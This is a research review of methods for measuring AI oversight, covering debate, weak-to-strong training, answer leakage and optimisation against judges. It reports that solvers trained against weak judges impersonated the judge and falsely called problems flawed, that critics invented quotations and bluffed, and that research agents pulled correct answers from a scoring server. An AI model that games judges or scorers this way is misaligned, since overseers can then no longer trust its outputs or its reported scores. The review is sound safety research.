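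A likely reason is that the judge has little to do in disagreement resolution. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The score therefore mainly measures how often the models persuade each other of the correct answer. On the hardest dataset, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer, and judge accuracy was below 40%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, so their results provide little evidence about supervising a model that doesn't.

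### A common benchmark and the agent score difference

Researchers use different tasks, models and baselines, which makes their protocols hard to compare. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose a shared software package that can run any protocol on any set of questions with known answers. They also propose a replacement for judge accuracy, because a judge who blindly trusts the model scores well when the model is usually right. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

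Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much a protocol rewards an AI system for telling the truth instead of lying. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question, with the system arguing for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in the other:

agent score difference = log(p) − log(q)

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the system has argued for it, and q is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the system has argued for that one. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference ln p − ln q is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the system assigns a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is 0. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same exchange, so the score is another measure of how well the judge does.

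Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator that the judge lacked. Using a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms, they got 1.37 to 1.42 for debate, 1.24 for the judge alone and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. The judge was much less able to reward honesty when it questioned a single persuasive consultant than when it had no help. Debate scored only slightly higher than the judge alone, and the experiment covered only one task and one judge. The score also relies on models that lie convincingly when told to, and they may not behave like a model that lies without being told to.

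### When the supervisor's experience does not match the task

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the weak supervisor learns from the same kind of data that it later labels, but a human supervisor of future systems will often have to judge unfamiliar work. Jeon and colleagues imitated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs that had been corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet, so its PGR was negative. On uncorrupted photographs, plain training gave a PGR of about 0.61.

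PGR averaged only 0.02 on three more natural changes: wildlife cameras in new places, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. PGR fell less on text. With product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, it fell from 0.53 to 0.30 for one pair of models and from 0.31 to 0.11 for another. When the supervisor had learned to judge helpfulness and had to judge harmlessness, PGR hardly changed, at 0.22 compared with 0.23. But students in the unfamiliar setting had about three times as many training examples on this task, which may have hidden some of the loss.

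Jeon and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using several weak supervisors. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. With three supervisors, average PGR on the three image tasks rose to 0.16, still far below the result on familiar photographs.

A supervisor can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. If most training photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how the result depends on the share of minority examples, such as cows in deserts. Let a be this share in the supervisor's training data, b the share in the examples it labels for the student, and t the share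 in the final test. In the simplest case of their mathematical model, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the extra error due to the cue is

supervisor: k × (t − a)²

student: k × (b − a)²

where k is larger when the groups are easier to tell apart. Suppose the test is balanced (t = 0.5), the supervisor saw 40% minority examples and the student sees 10%. The supervisor's extra error is 0.01k and the student's is 0.09k, nine times as large. If k is large enough, the student does worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

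Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from very unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced examples reduced its gain over the supervisor, although balanced data would normally seem safer. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about gave better results than plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons.

### From easy questions to hard ones

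Developers could train a model on easy tasks with reliable labels, rather than hard tasks with unreliable ones, and hope that what it learns carries over to the hard tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that if this transfer were predictable, nobody would need to evaluate the hard task directly. But to confirm that an easy task is a good substitute, developers need some way to measure performance on the hard one.

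Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard datasets make such methods look too good. In one experiment, they trained a linear probe to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They also tested methods that use no labels at all and instead look for answers that are consistent with each other. They then made the data more realistic in three ways:

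- They added features that a model might notice more readily than truth, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one of the solutions.
- They made the training data unbalanced. In a test of whether computer commands were safe or malicious, up to 100% of the training examples were safe.
- They mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no factual answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about them.

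No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. In the task of classifying political statements as factually correct or incorrect, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining several predictors, or mixing easy labelled examples with the label-free methods, helped only partly.

### From questions to practical work

Nearly all of these experiments use written questions or short, self-contained problems, so the gains they measure may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

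The trial was meant to assess the risk of misuse, so a lack of benefit was reassuring, but it would be disappointing in oversight research. The participants also carried out procedures themselves rather than checking an AI system's work. A sandwiching experiment closer to practice would have non-experts supervise a model through a whole piece of work and experts check the finished product.

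## Finding leaked answers

A supervision method can also score well because of leakage. Even if experimenters withhold the answer key, they can't remove every clue to the answers. The strong model may have read the answers during pretraining or passed some of its knowledge to its supervisor. Researchers may let the answers guide their decisions, and some judges know the answer before they start. Leakage usually makes oversight look easier than it is, but it can also hide a real benefit.

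### Answers in the pretraining text

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student is not trained on the correct labels for the task, but its pretraining data may have included the answers. One of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used is SciQ, a collection of simple science questions. They think it highly likely that similar questions appear in some form in the pretraining text of the GPT-4 series, for instance on online forums. If so, the student has already been trained on many such questions with human-level answers.

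A future model might instead acquire knowledge that no person has written down, for instance through reinforcement learning. If that knowledge is harder to draw out, a PGR measured on SciQ is too optimistic.

One warning sign is that a strong model can do the task with hardly any training. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompts that contained either no examples or five correctly labelled ones, on seven of the language tasks. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models, where five examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. When the weak model labelled the five examples, prompting the largest models matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

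A model can't learn much science from five examples, so it must already have been able to answer the questions. PGR can therefore overstate how much the weak labels contributed. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, for a PGR of 0.7. If the same strong model scores 78% when asked without any labels, the weak labels added only 3 of the 21 points the student gained over its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work best on tasks that are likely to appear in text, but they had not tested this.

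"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses three kinds of task, which differ in how much of the answer was probably in the pretraining text. The language datasets resemble material on the web. For chess, the pretraining text included games by players rated 1800 or higher, but those players did not always make the best moves. The chatbot preferences came from OpenAI's private data. PGR was most promising on the language datasets and poorest on the preferences, as we would expect if leakage mattered, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

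Burns and colleagues partly address this concern with an experiment in which AlexNet supervised two vision models. Both students were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Their PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42, close to the typical result on the language datasets, which suggests that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining.

However, the experiment covers only one dataset and two students. The DINO models had also learned from photographs in ImageNet, which people assembled to illustrate the categories in the test. The choice of photographs may have made those categories easier to learn, even without labels. People can also recognise most of the objects, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond human ability.

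Researchers can check how much a supervisor contributes by testing the model without the supervisor's labels. Canavan and colleagues do this with two baselines. In one, the model answers without seeing any examples. In the other, it sees examples with random labels, which reveal the task's format but not the right answers. If random labels work nearly as well as a weak supervisor's, the supervisor has contributed little except the format.

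Methods that use no outside labels provide a harder comparison. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents one such method. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning on its labels can match fine-tuning on correct labels when the training set is small. On tasks where this happens, a high PGR is evidence about the strong model, not its supervisor. Tasks on which label-free methods fail are more useful for studying supervision.

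Researchers can also follow Awano and Suzuki in reporting how many weak labels the student needs to reach its final score, because a student needs fewer if pretraining has prepared it well.

These checks show that a model already had the ability, but not whether that ability came from leaked answers or from a general understanding of the subject. The checkpoint experiments by Yao and colleagues have the same limitation, since later checkpoints have been trained on more answers and have also learned more general concepts. To separate the two explanations, researchers can search the training text for the test questions, but this misses reworded questions. Without access to the text, they can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it reproduces the second half word for word, or compare its accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on new ones of similar difficulty.

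### Supervisors that resemble the strong model

Developers often train small language models on text written by larger ones, a practice called distillation. If an experiment's weak supervisor was trained this way, its labels may contain some of the larger model's knowledge. The supervisor may also have learned the larger model's mistakes, which it would then tend to miss. Even without distillation, models trained on similar text can share knowledge and errors.

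Many experiments are vulnerable to this problem. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater and the judge came from the same developer. EleutherAI reduced the risk in its replication by pairing a Qwen supervisor with a Llama student.

A stronger model can also influence the student through its training data. The extra training on the text of conversations and replies, without people's ratings, raised PGR on chatbot preferences by 10 to 20 points. But people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information much as pretraining does. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from leakage.

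Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a way to measure how similar two models are. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

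Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more.

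Goel and colleagues first had nine models judge, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

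This bias is most dangerous when a model's verdict replaces the answer key, because mistakes that the judge shares with the model it is grading then go unnoticed. In an experiment with known answers, those mistakes at least lower the judge's measured accuracy.

The researchers also studied weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's experiment. They measured each student's gain over its own accuracy before training. Students gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisors more (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

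| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that either the supervisor or the strong model trained on correct labels could answer | 89.2% |

The supervisor was more accurate than the untrained strong model because it had already been trained on correct labels. Nobody could train a supervisor this way for a task whose answers are unknown. Some of what the supervisor learned seems to have reached the student. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels, the student answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it could be ordinary variation between training runs.

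If a supervisor can teach the student something new, the usual ceiling is too low. On these averages, performance gap recovered (PGR) is 3.3 ÷ 7.1, or 0.46, with the usual ceiling and 3.3 ÷ 10.0, or 0.33, with the 89.2% ceiling.

Close similarity between supervisor and student can therefore bias a result in either direction. Shared knowledge improves the supervisor's labels, while shared errors leave the student less to gain. The simplest test is to repeat the experiment with a less similar supervisor and report CAPA for each pair. The AlexNet experiment is less prone to this bias than most, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and DINO from 2021, so the supervisor can't have learned anything from its students.

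Less similar supervisors may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so that distillation within a company could not explain the result. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. These findings are all correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers have not shown that similarity itself causes the smaller gains.

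### Researchers who consult the answers

Researchers need the correct answers to score an experiment, but they can also use them, knowingly or not, to improve the result. For example, a student model's accuracy often rises and then falls during training, so someone with the answer key can stop training at the peak.

Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student best matched the correct labels, rather than training to the end, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points on chatbot preferences. An alternative that doesn't use the correct labels is to stop when the student best matches weak labels it has not trained on. They did this for their main language results, where stopping on correct labels would have raised PGR by a further 10 points.

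The size of the bias also depends on the training method. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels to decide when to stop training, instead of the honest stopping rule, raised results by about 15 points with plain training. The gain was only about 5 points with the confidence loss, which already makes the student copy the supervisor less. If researchers used correct labels to decide when to stop both methods, they would understate the advantage of the confidence loss.

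Theory also suggests why it can matter so much when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which a strong model trains on abundant weakly labelled data. If training stops at the right point, the model predicts the true label for every training example, including those its supervisor labelled wrongly. Early stopping is not necessary for a gain in this setting.

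Research on cheap, error-prone labels had the same problem before weak-to-strong experiments began. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five methods for training on these weak labels, which come from sources such as keyword rules. Earlier studies had used a separate set of correct labels to choose training settings and stopping times. When the settings were chosen this way, all the methods beat the weak labels on eight datasets. When Zhu and colleagues chose the settings with weak labels instead, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with settings picked at random.

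The correct labels had therefore produced much of the improvement that they were supposed to measure. Training directly on them usually worked better. On most of the text-classification tasks, training on about ten correct examples per category was enough to outperform one of the best weak-label methods. Anyone who uses correct labels to make choices should report how well the strong model does when trained directly on those labels.

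This can't fully explain the results on OpenAI's language tasks, because the students there beat their supervisors even with the honest stopping rule. Those students were also much larger than the model Zhu and colleagues used.

Repeated testing leaks information more slowly. Each score depends partly on which questions are in the test, so the best of many scores is usually inflated by luck. Suppose researchers try 50 variants of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points. If the scores varied independently, the best would be about 73%. With a floor of 65% and a ceiling of 80%, the researchers would report a PGR of about 0.55, when the true value is 0.33. In practice, the inflation would be smaller because the variants would answer the same questions in similar ways.

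Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, so good results there can't come from tuning on them. But this protection is weaker for later researchers who develop new methods on the same public datasets after seeing which earlier methods worked.

AI agents can test far more variants than people can. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the Anthropic agents with the PGR of 0.97 on chatbot preferences could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and that some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. The researchers acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Including questions from different sources did not solve this,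 because the agents received scores on those too.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. In the trial on a production model, a method with a PGR of 0.78 gained only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Poor transfer doesn't prove that answers had leaked. The method that failed on code, for example, relied on the strong model's unaided predictions, which were much weaker there. Still, only fresh data can show how much of a score holds up outside the original test, so Wen and colleagues recommend entirely new datasets.

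Even experiments on label-free methods can use the answers in small ways. A probe trained without labels may separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is true. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever interpretation scored better, which requires correct labels. A useless probe that scores 48% under one interpretation would then be given a score of 52%. They also include a randomly chosen probe as a baseline, and the comparison remains fair if that probe receives the same help.

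### Judges who already know the answer

A judge or participant who knows the answer will be right whatever the AI system says. This raises accuracy but tends to hide differences between methods, because only people who don't know the answer can benefit from help.

We can estimate the effect from accuracy without help. Suppose some judges know the answer to a question with two options and the rest guess. If unaided accuracy is 60%, then 20% of the judges know the answer and half of the other 80% guess correctly. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues scored 60% unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. If the 20% who knew were always right, the others scored

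consultancy: (78 − 20) ÷ 80 = 72.5%

debate: (88 − 20) ÷ 80 = 85%

Debate's advantage grows from 10 points to 12.5. This correction is rough, because many judges may have had only a hint from the wording, and a persuasive consultant may have talked some of them out of a correct answer.

The problem is worse when most judges know the answer. If 80% know it and debate raises accuracy among the others from 50% to 85%, overall accuracy rises only from 90% to 97%. The final score is high mostly because so many judges already knew the answer.

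An unaided baseline reveals this kind of leakage only if the judges are comparable. Researchers can give some judges the questions without help, or record every judge's answer before the debate begins, as Carro and colleagues did. But judges who commit to an answer before the debate may be less willing to change it.

In sandwiching experiments, participants who know too much raise the unaided baseline and shrink the gain. Researchers can screen them out, but should do it with separate questions before the experiment. If they exclude people for scoring well on the unaided part, they also exclude some who were just lucky, which lowers the baseline and makes the assistant look more helpful than it is.

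Newly written questions help most with model judges, whose training data may include published ones. But new wording is not enough if the facts are old, which probably explains why some commercial models scored so well, before any debate, on the statements Carro and colleagues wrote. Unpublished documents and events after the model's training data ends are better sources. An old text can still be suitable if the judge shows no sign of having memorized it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% on the hidden stories without help, no better than guessing. Researchers have to repeat this check for every new judge, because the next model may have trained on the questions after they were published.

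## What happens when the score is optimised

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to this law: developers reward a model using an imperfect measure of what they want, and optimising strongly for that measure makes it less reliable.

Optimisation affects measures of oversight in two ways. When developers train a model to satisfy a judge, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When researchers or AI agents try many methods and keep the one with the highest score, that method may work well on one test and little else. Debate is the main case of training against a judge, and an experiment on PGR is the clearest example of searching for higher scores.

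### Training against a weaker judge

Most debate experiments use models not trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind did train a model to win them. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts replace human ratings.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was kept unchanged during training. On its own, Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The larger model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

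Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge alone:** the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** the same model also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- **Correct answers:** a program compares the final answer with the answer key. This gives the ceiling.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Except in the runs that set the ceiling, the researchers used the answer key only to monitor the runs.

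| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, which Kenton and colleagues report as 45% of the performance gap recovered. This percentage depends on the floor used to measure the gap, which here is the judge's score when working alone.

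The 45% is also a ratio of two small differences, so it is much less certain than the accuracies. It would fall to 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, or rise to 66% if the true ceiling were 75.9%, with the other two figures unchanged in each case. The ceiling comes from a single training run, the judge-alone figure from three and the debate figure from four. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

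Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and may train past that point. With the judge alone, accuracy rose early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked the Matthews coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It fell steadily when the judge worked alone and was sustained for much longer with debate. They define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient.

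### What the solver learned to do

With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert passages written to look like comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

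The reward alone would not have exposed this, even on new problems, because the judge's approval rose on those as well as on the training problems. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Testing on new problems can therefore show that a model has memorised its training problems, but detecting that it has learned to fool the judge requires checking its answers against the correct ones.

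In debate, the solver no longer posed as the judge late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. Under the default instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it got no reward when the judge accepted a solution.

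Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the model hack the judge faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, which then fell faster.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. All three limits kept the contest balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

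Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it. The word limit is one such restriction, which the researchers arrived at after seeing an experiment go wrong. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. On problems where nobody knows the answers, developers could still notice a critic that wins every time, but they would find it harder to tell whether a shorter limit had made the judge more accurate or had only evened out the wins.

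The judge's ability matters too. In another experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. When this judge worked alone, the solver hacked it very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, accuracy was nearly as high as in debate with the normal judge.

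The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations. Accuracy can therefore improve after training even when a reader would not want to rely on the debates.

The researchers also tested a critic trained with the answer key against solutions from a fixed model. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic evidently had knowledge that it could not get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too unwilling to change its verdict.

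In a test of deliberate misbehaviour, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it, both with the judge alone and with debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly mild test. The easiest way for the model to score higher was to ignore one sentence in its prompt. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

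### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and got a less reassuring result in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from the harder levels of a standard mathematics test. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it and the judge gave a verdict. A longer version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

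The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and finished between the accuracy reached without a critic and the accuracy reached with correct answers as the reward. But in the longer version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn, then called the solution wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

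Training can still work with such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, it accepts 8 of them and rejects nearly all of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is about 28%, far worse than a coin toss, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The Matthews coefficient is low but positive, at about 0.12.

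Judge accuracy can understate or overstate how well debate works as a training method. A judge that gets most verdicts wrong may still teach the model to solve problems, while a judge that starts out accurate may become less accurate as the model trains against it. Researchers need to measure and report the accuracy of both the judge and the model throughout training.

Wells and colleagues attribute the spurious criticism to rules that reward the critic only when the judge rejects a solution and let it speak last. Google DeepMind's basic two-turn debate had the same rules, but its normal judge stayed reliable for much longer. The short word limits may explain the difference, and so may the stronger judge, since Google DeepMind's critic also started bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge.

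Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the questions before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it with a tight limit on the length of its reasoning. The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most. Wells and colleagues present their result as an illustration, because it comes from one random seed and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. With a stronger judge, which was almost perfectly accurate at the start, debate had no visible advantage.

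### Whether the critic has to be trained

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied the same optimisation pressure without the expense of training runs. They had a model write many solutions and selected those the judge rated highest, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Each question had a pool of 50 solutions, with 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique.

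Best-of-n selection means drawing n solutions from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. If a pool of N solutions runs from rank 1 (the worst score) to rank N (the best), the probability of keeping the solution with rank r is

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, about 18% when n is 10 and about 33% when n is 20. Researchers can raise n to increase the optimisation pressure gradually and check whether the selected solutions become more accurate or only more convincing. They can test the critic the same way by selecting the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence.

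Gould and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the solutions and arguments and a weaker open model as the main judge. They tested 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, abstract grid puzzles and formal proofs that a computer can check. Selecting for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate on programming and proofs, but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points.

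Adding a critic reduced the harm on programming and proofs. Adding a reply from the solver helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. To check whether the gains came simply from more text, the researchers let the solver think for longer. Debate still did better than longer thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

Overall, selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary critic told to find faults. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques gave a large improvement, while choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with replies. A stronger critic helped on some programming questions by finding an input on which the code failed.

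This appears to conflict with Google DeepMind's experience. In preliminary experiments, critics that were not trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both was essential. This is possibly because selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while training can gradually produce tricks the model would almost never have tried before. An ordinary critic may be good enough against mild selection and still fail against a solver that has thousands of training steps to learn its weaknesses.

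The evidence from selection is also limited. Gould and colleagues used few questions, and their estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, so they could have missed a modest benefit from a better critic. They regard success under best-of-n selection as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### Agents that search for a higher PGR

Anthropic tested how far a search by AI agents could raise performance gap recovered (PGR), using Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

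Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and submit predictions for scoring. The agents shared their findings in a forum and could use one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. The agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

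The human researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, start from the researchers' code and run experiments for 800 hours, so the comparison is not between equal efforts. The result is good evidence that a large automated search can raise this score cheaply, but weaker evidence that an agent has better research ideas than a person with the same number of attempts.

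### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, including EM posterior, which reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating when to believe the weak supervisor. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating unknown answers and improving the model that produces the estimates.

1. Before any training, the program asks the strong model which reply is better. It uses several wordings and presents the replies in both orders, then averages the answers.
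2. For each pair of replies, it records how confident the weak supervisor is, how confident the strong model is, how much the strong model's answer changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor gave.
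4. It combines the strong model's opinion with the supervisor's label to calculate a new probability that each reply is better.
5. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, uses the trained model's predictions to improve the estimated error rates, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 70%, but the supervisor prefers B. On examples like this one, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is

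(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The supervisor's label lowers the probability that A is better only from 70% to 61%, because the label isn't very reliable here. If the supervisor chose B 10% of the time when A was better and 90% of the time when B was better, the probability would fall to 21%.

A more successful method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied even more on the strong model's internal knowledge. It searched the model's activations for a pattern that reversed when the two replies swapped places, as a real preference should. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern matched the weak label. It then made small random changes to the model and favoured those that made its answers more confident and more consistent under swapping. Finally, it combined the predictions of 16 separately trained models. Combining models often improves accuracy by itself, so the fairest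 ceiling for this method would also combine 16 models trained on correct labels.

### What happened outside the original task

In the mathematics tests, the student had to decide whether solutions were correct, and in the code tests, whether programs worked. The researchers could adjust each method's settings but could not add or remove components.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
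|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second method, which relied on the strong model's unaided answers, made the student worse than its supervisor on code. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the chat scores alone.

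In the production trial, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of chat preferences. The 0.5-point gain could have been due to chance.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. The company's news page says the researchers tried the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical post by Wen and colleagues says it was EM posterior, which scored 0.78 and which the post calls one of the top-performing ideas. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and explains why the method failed. If so, neither account reports a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

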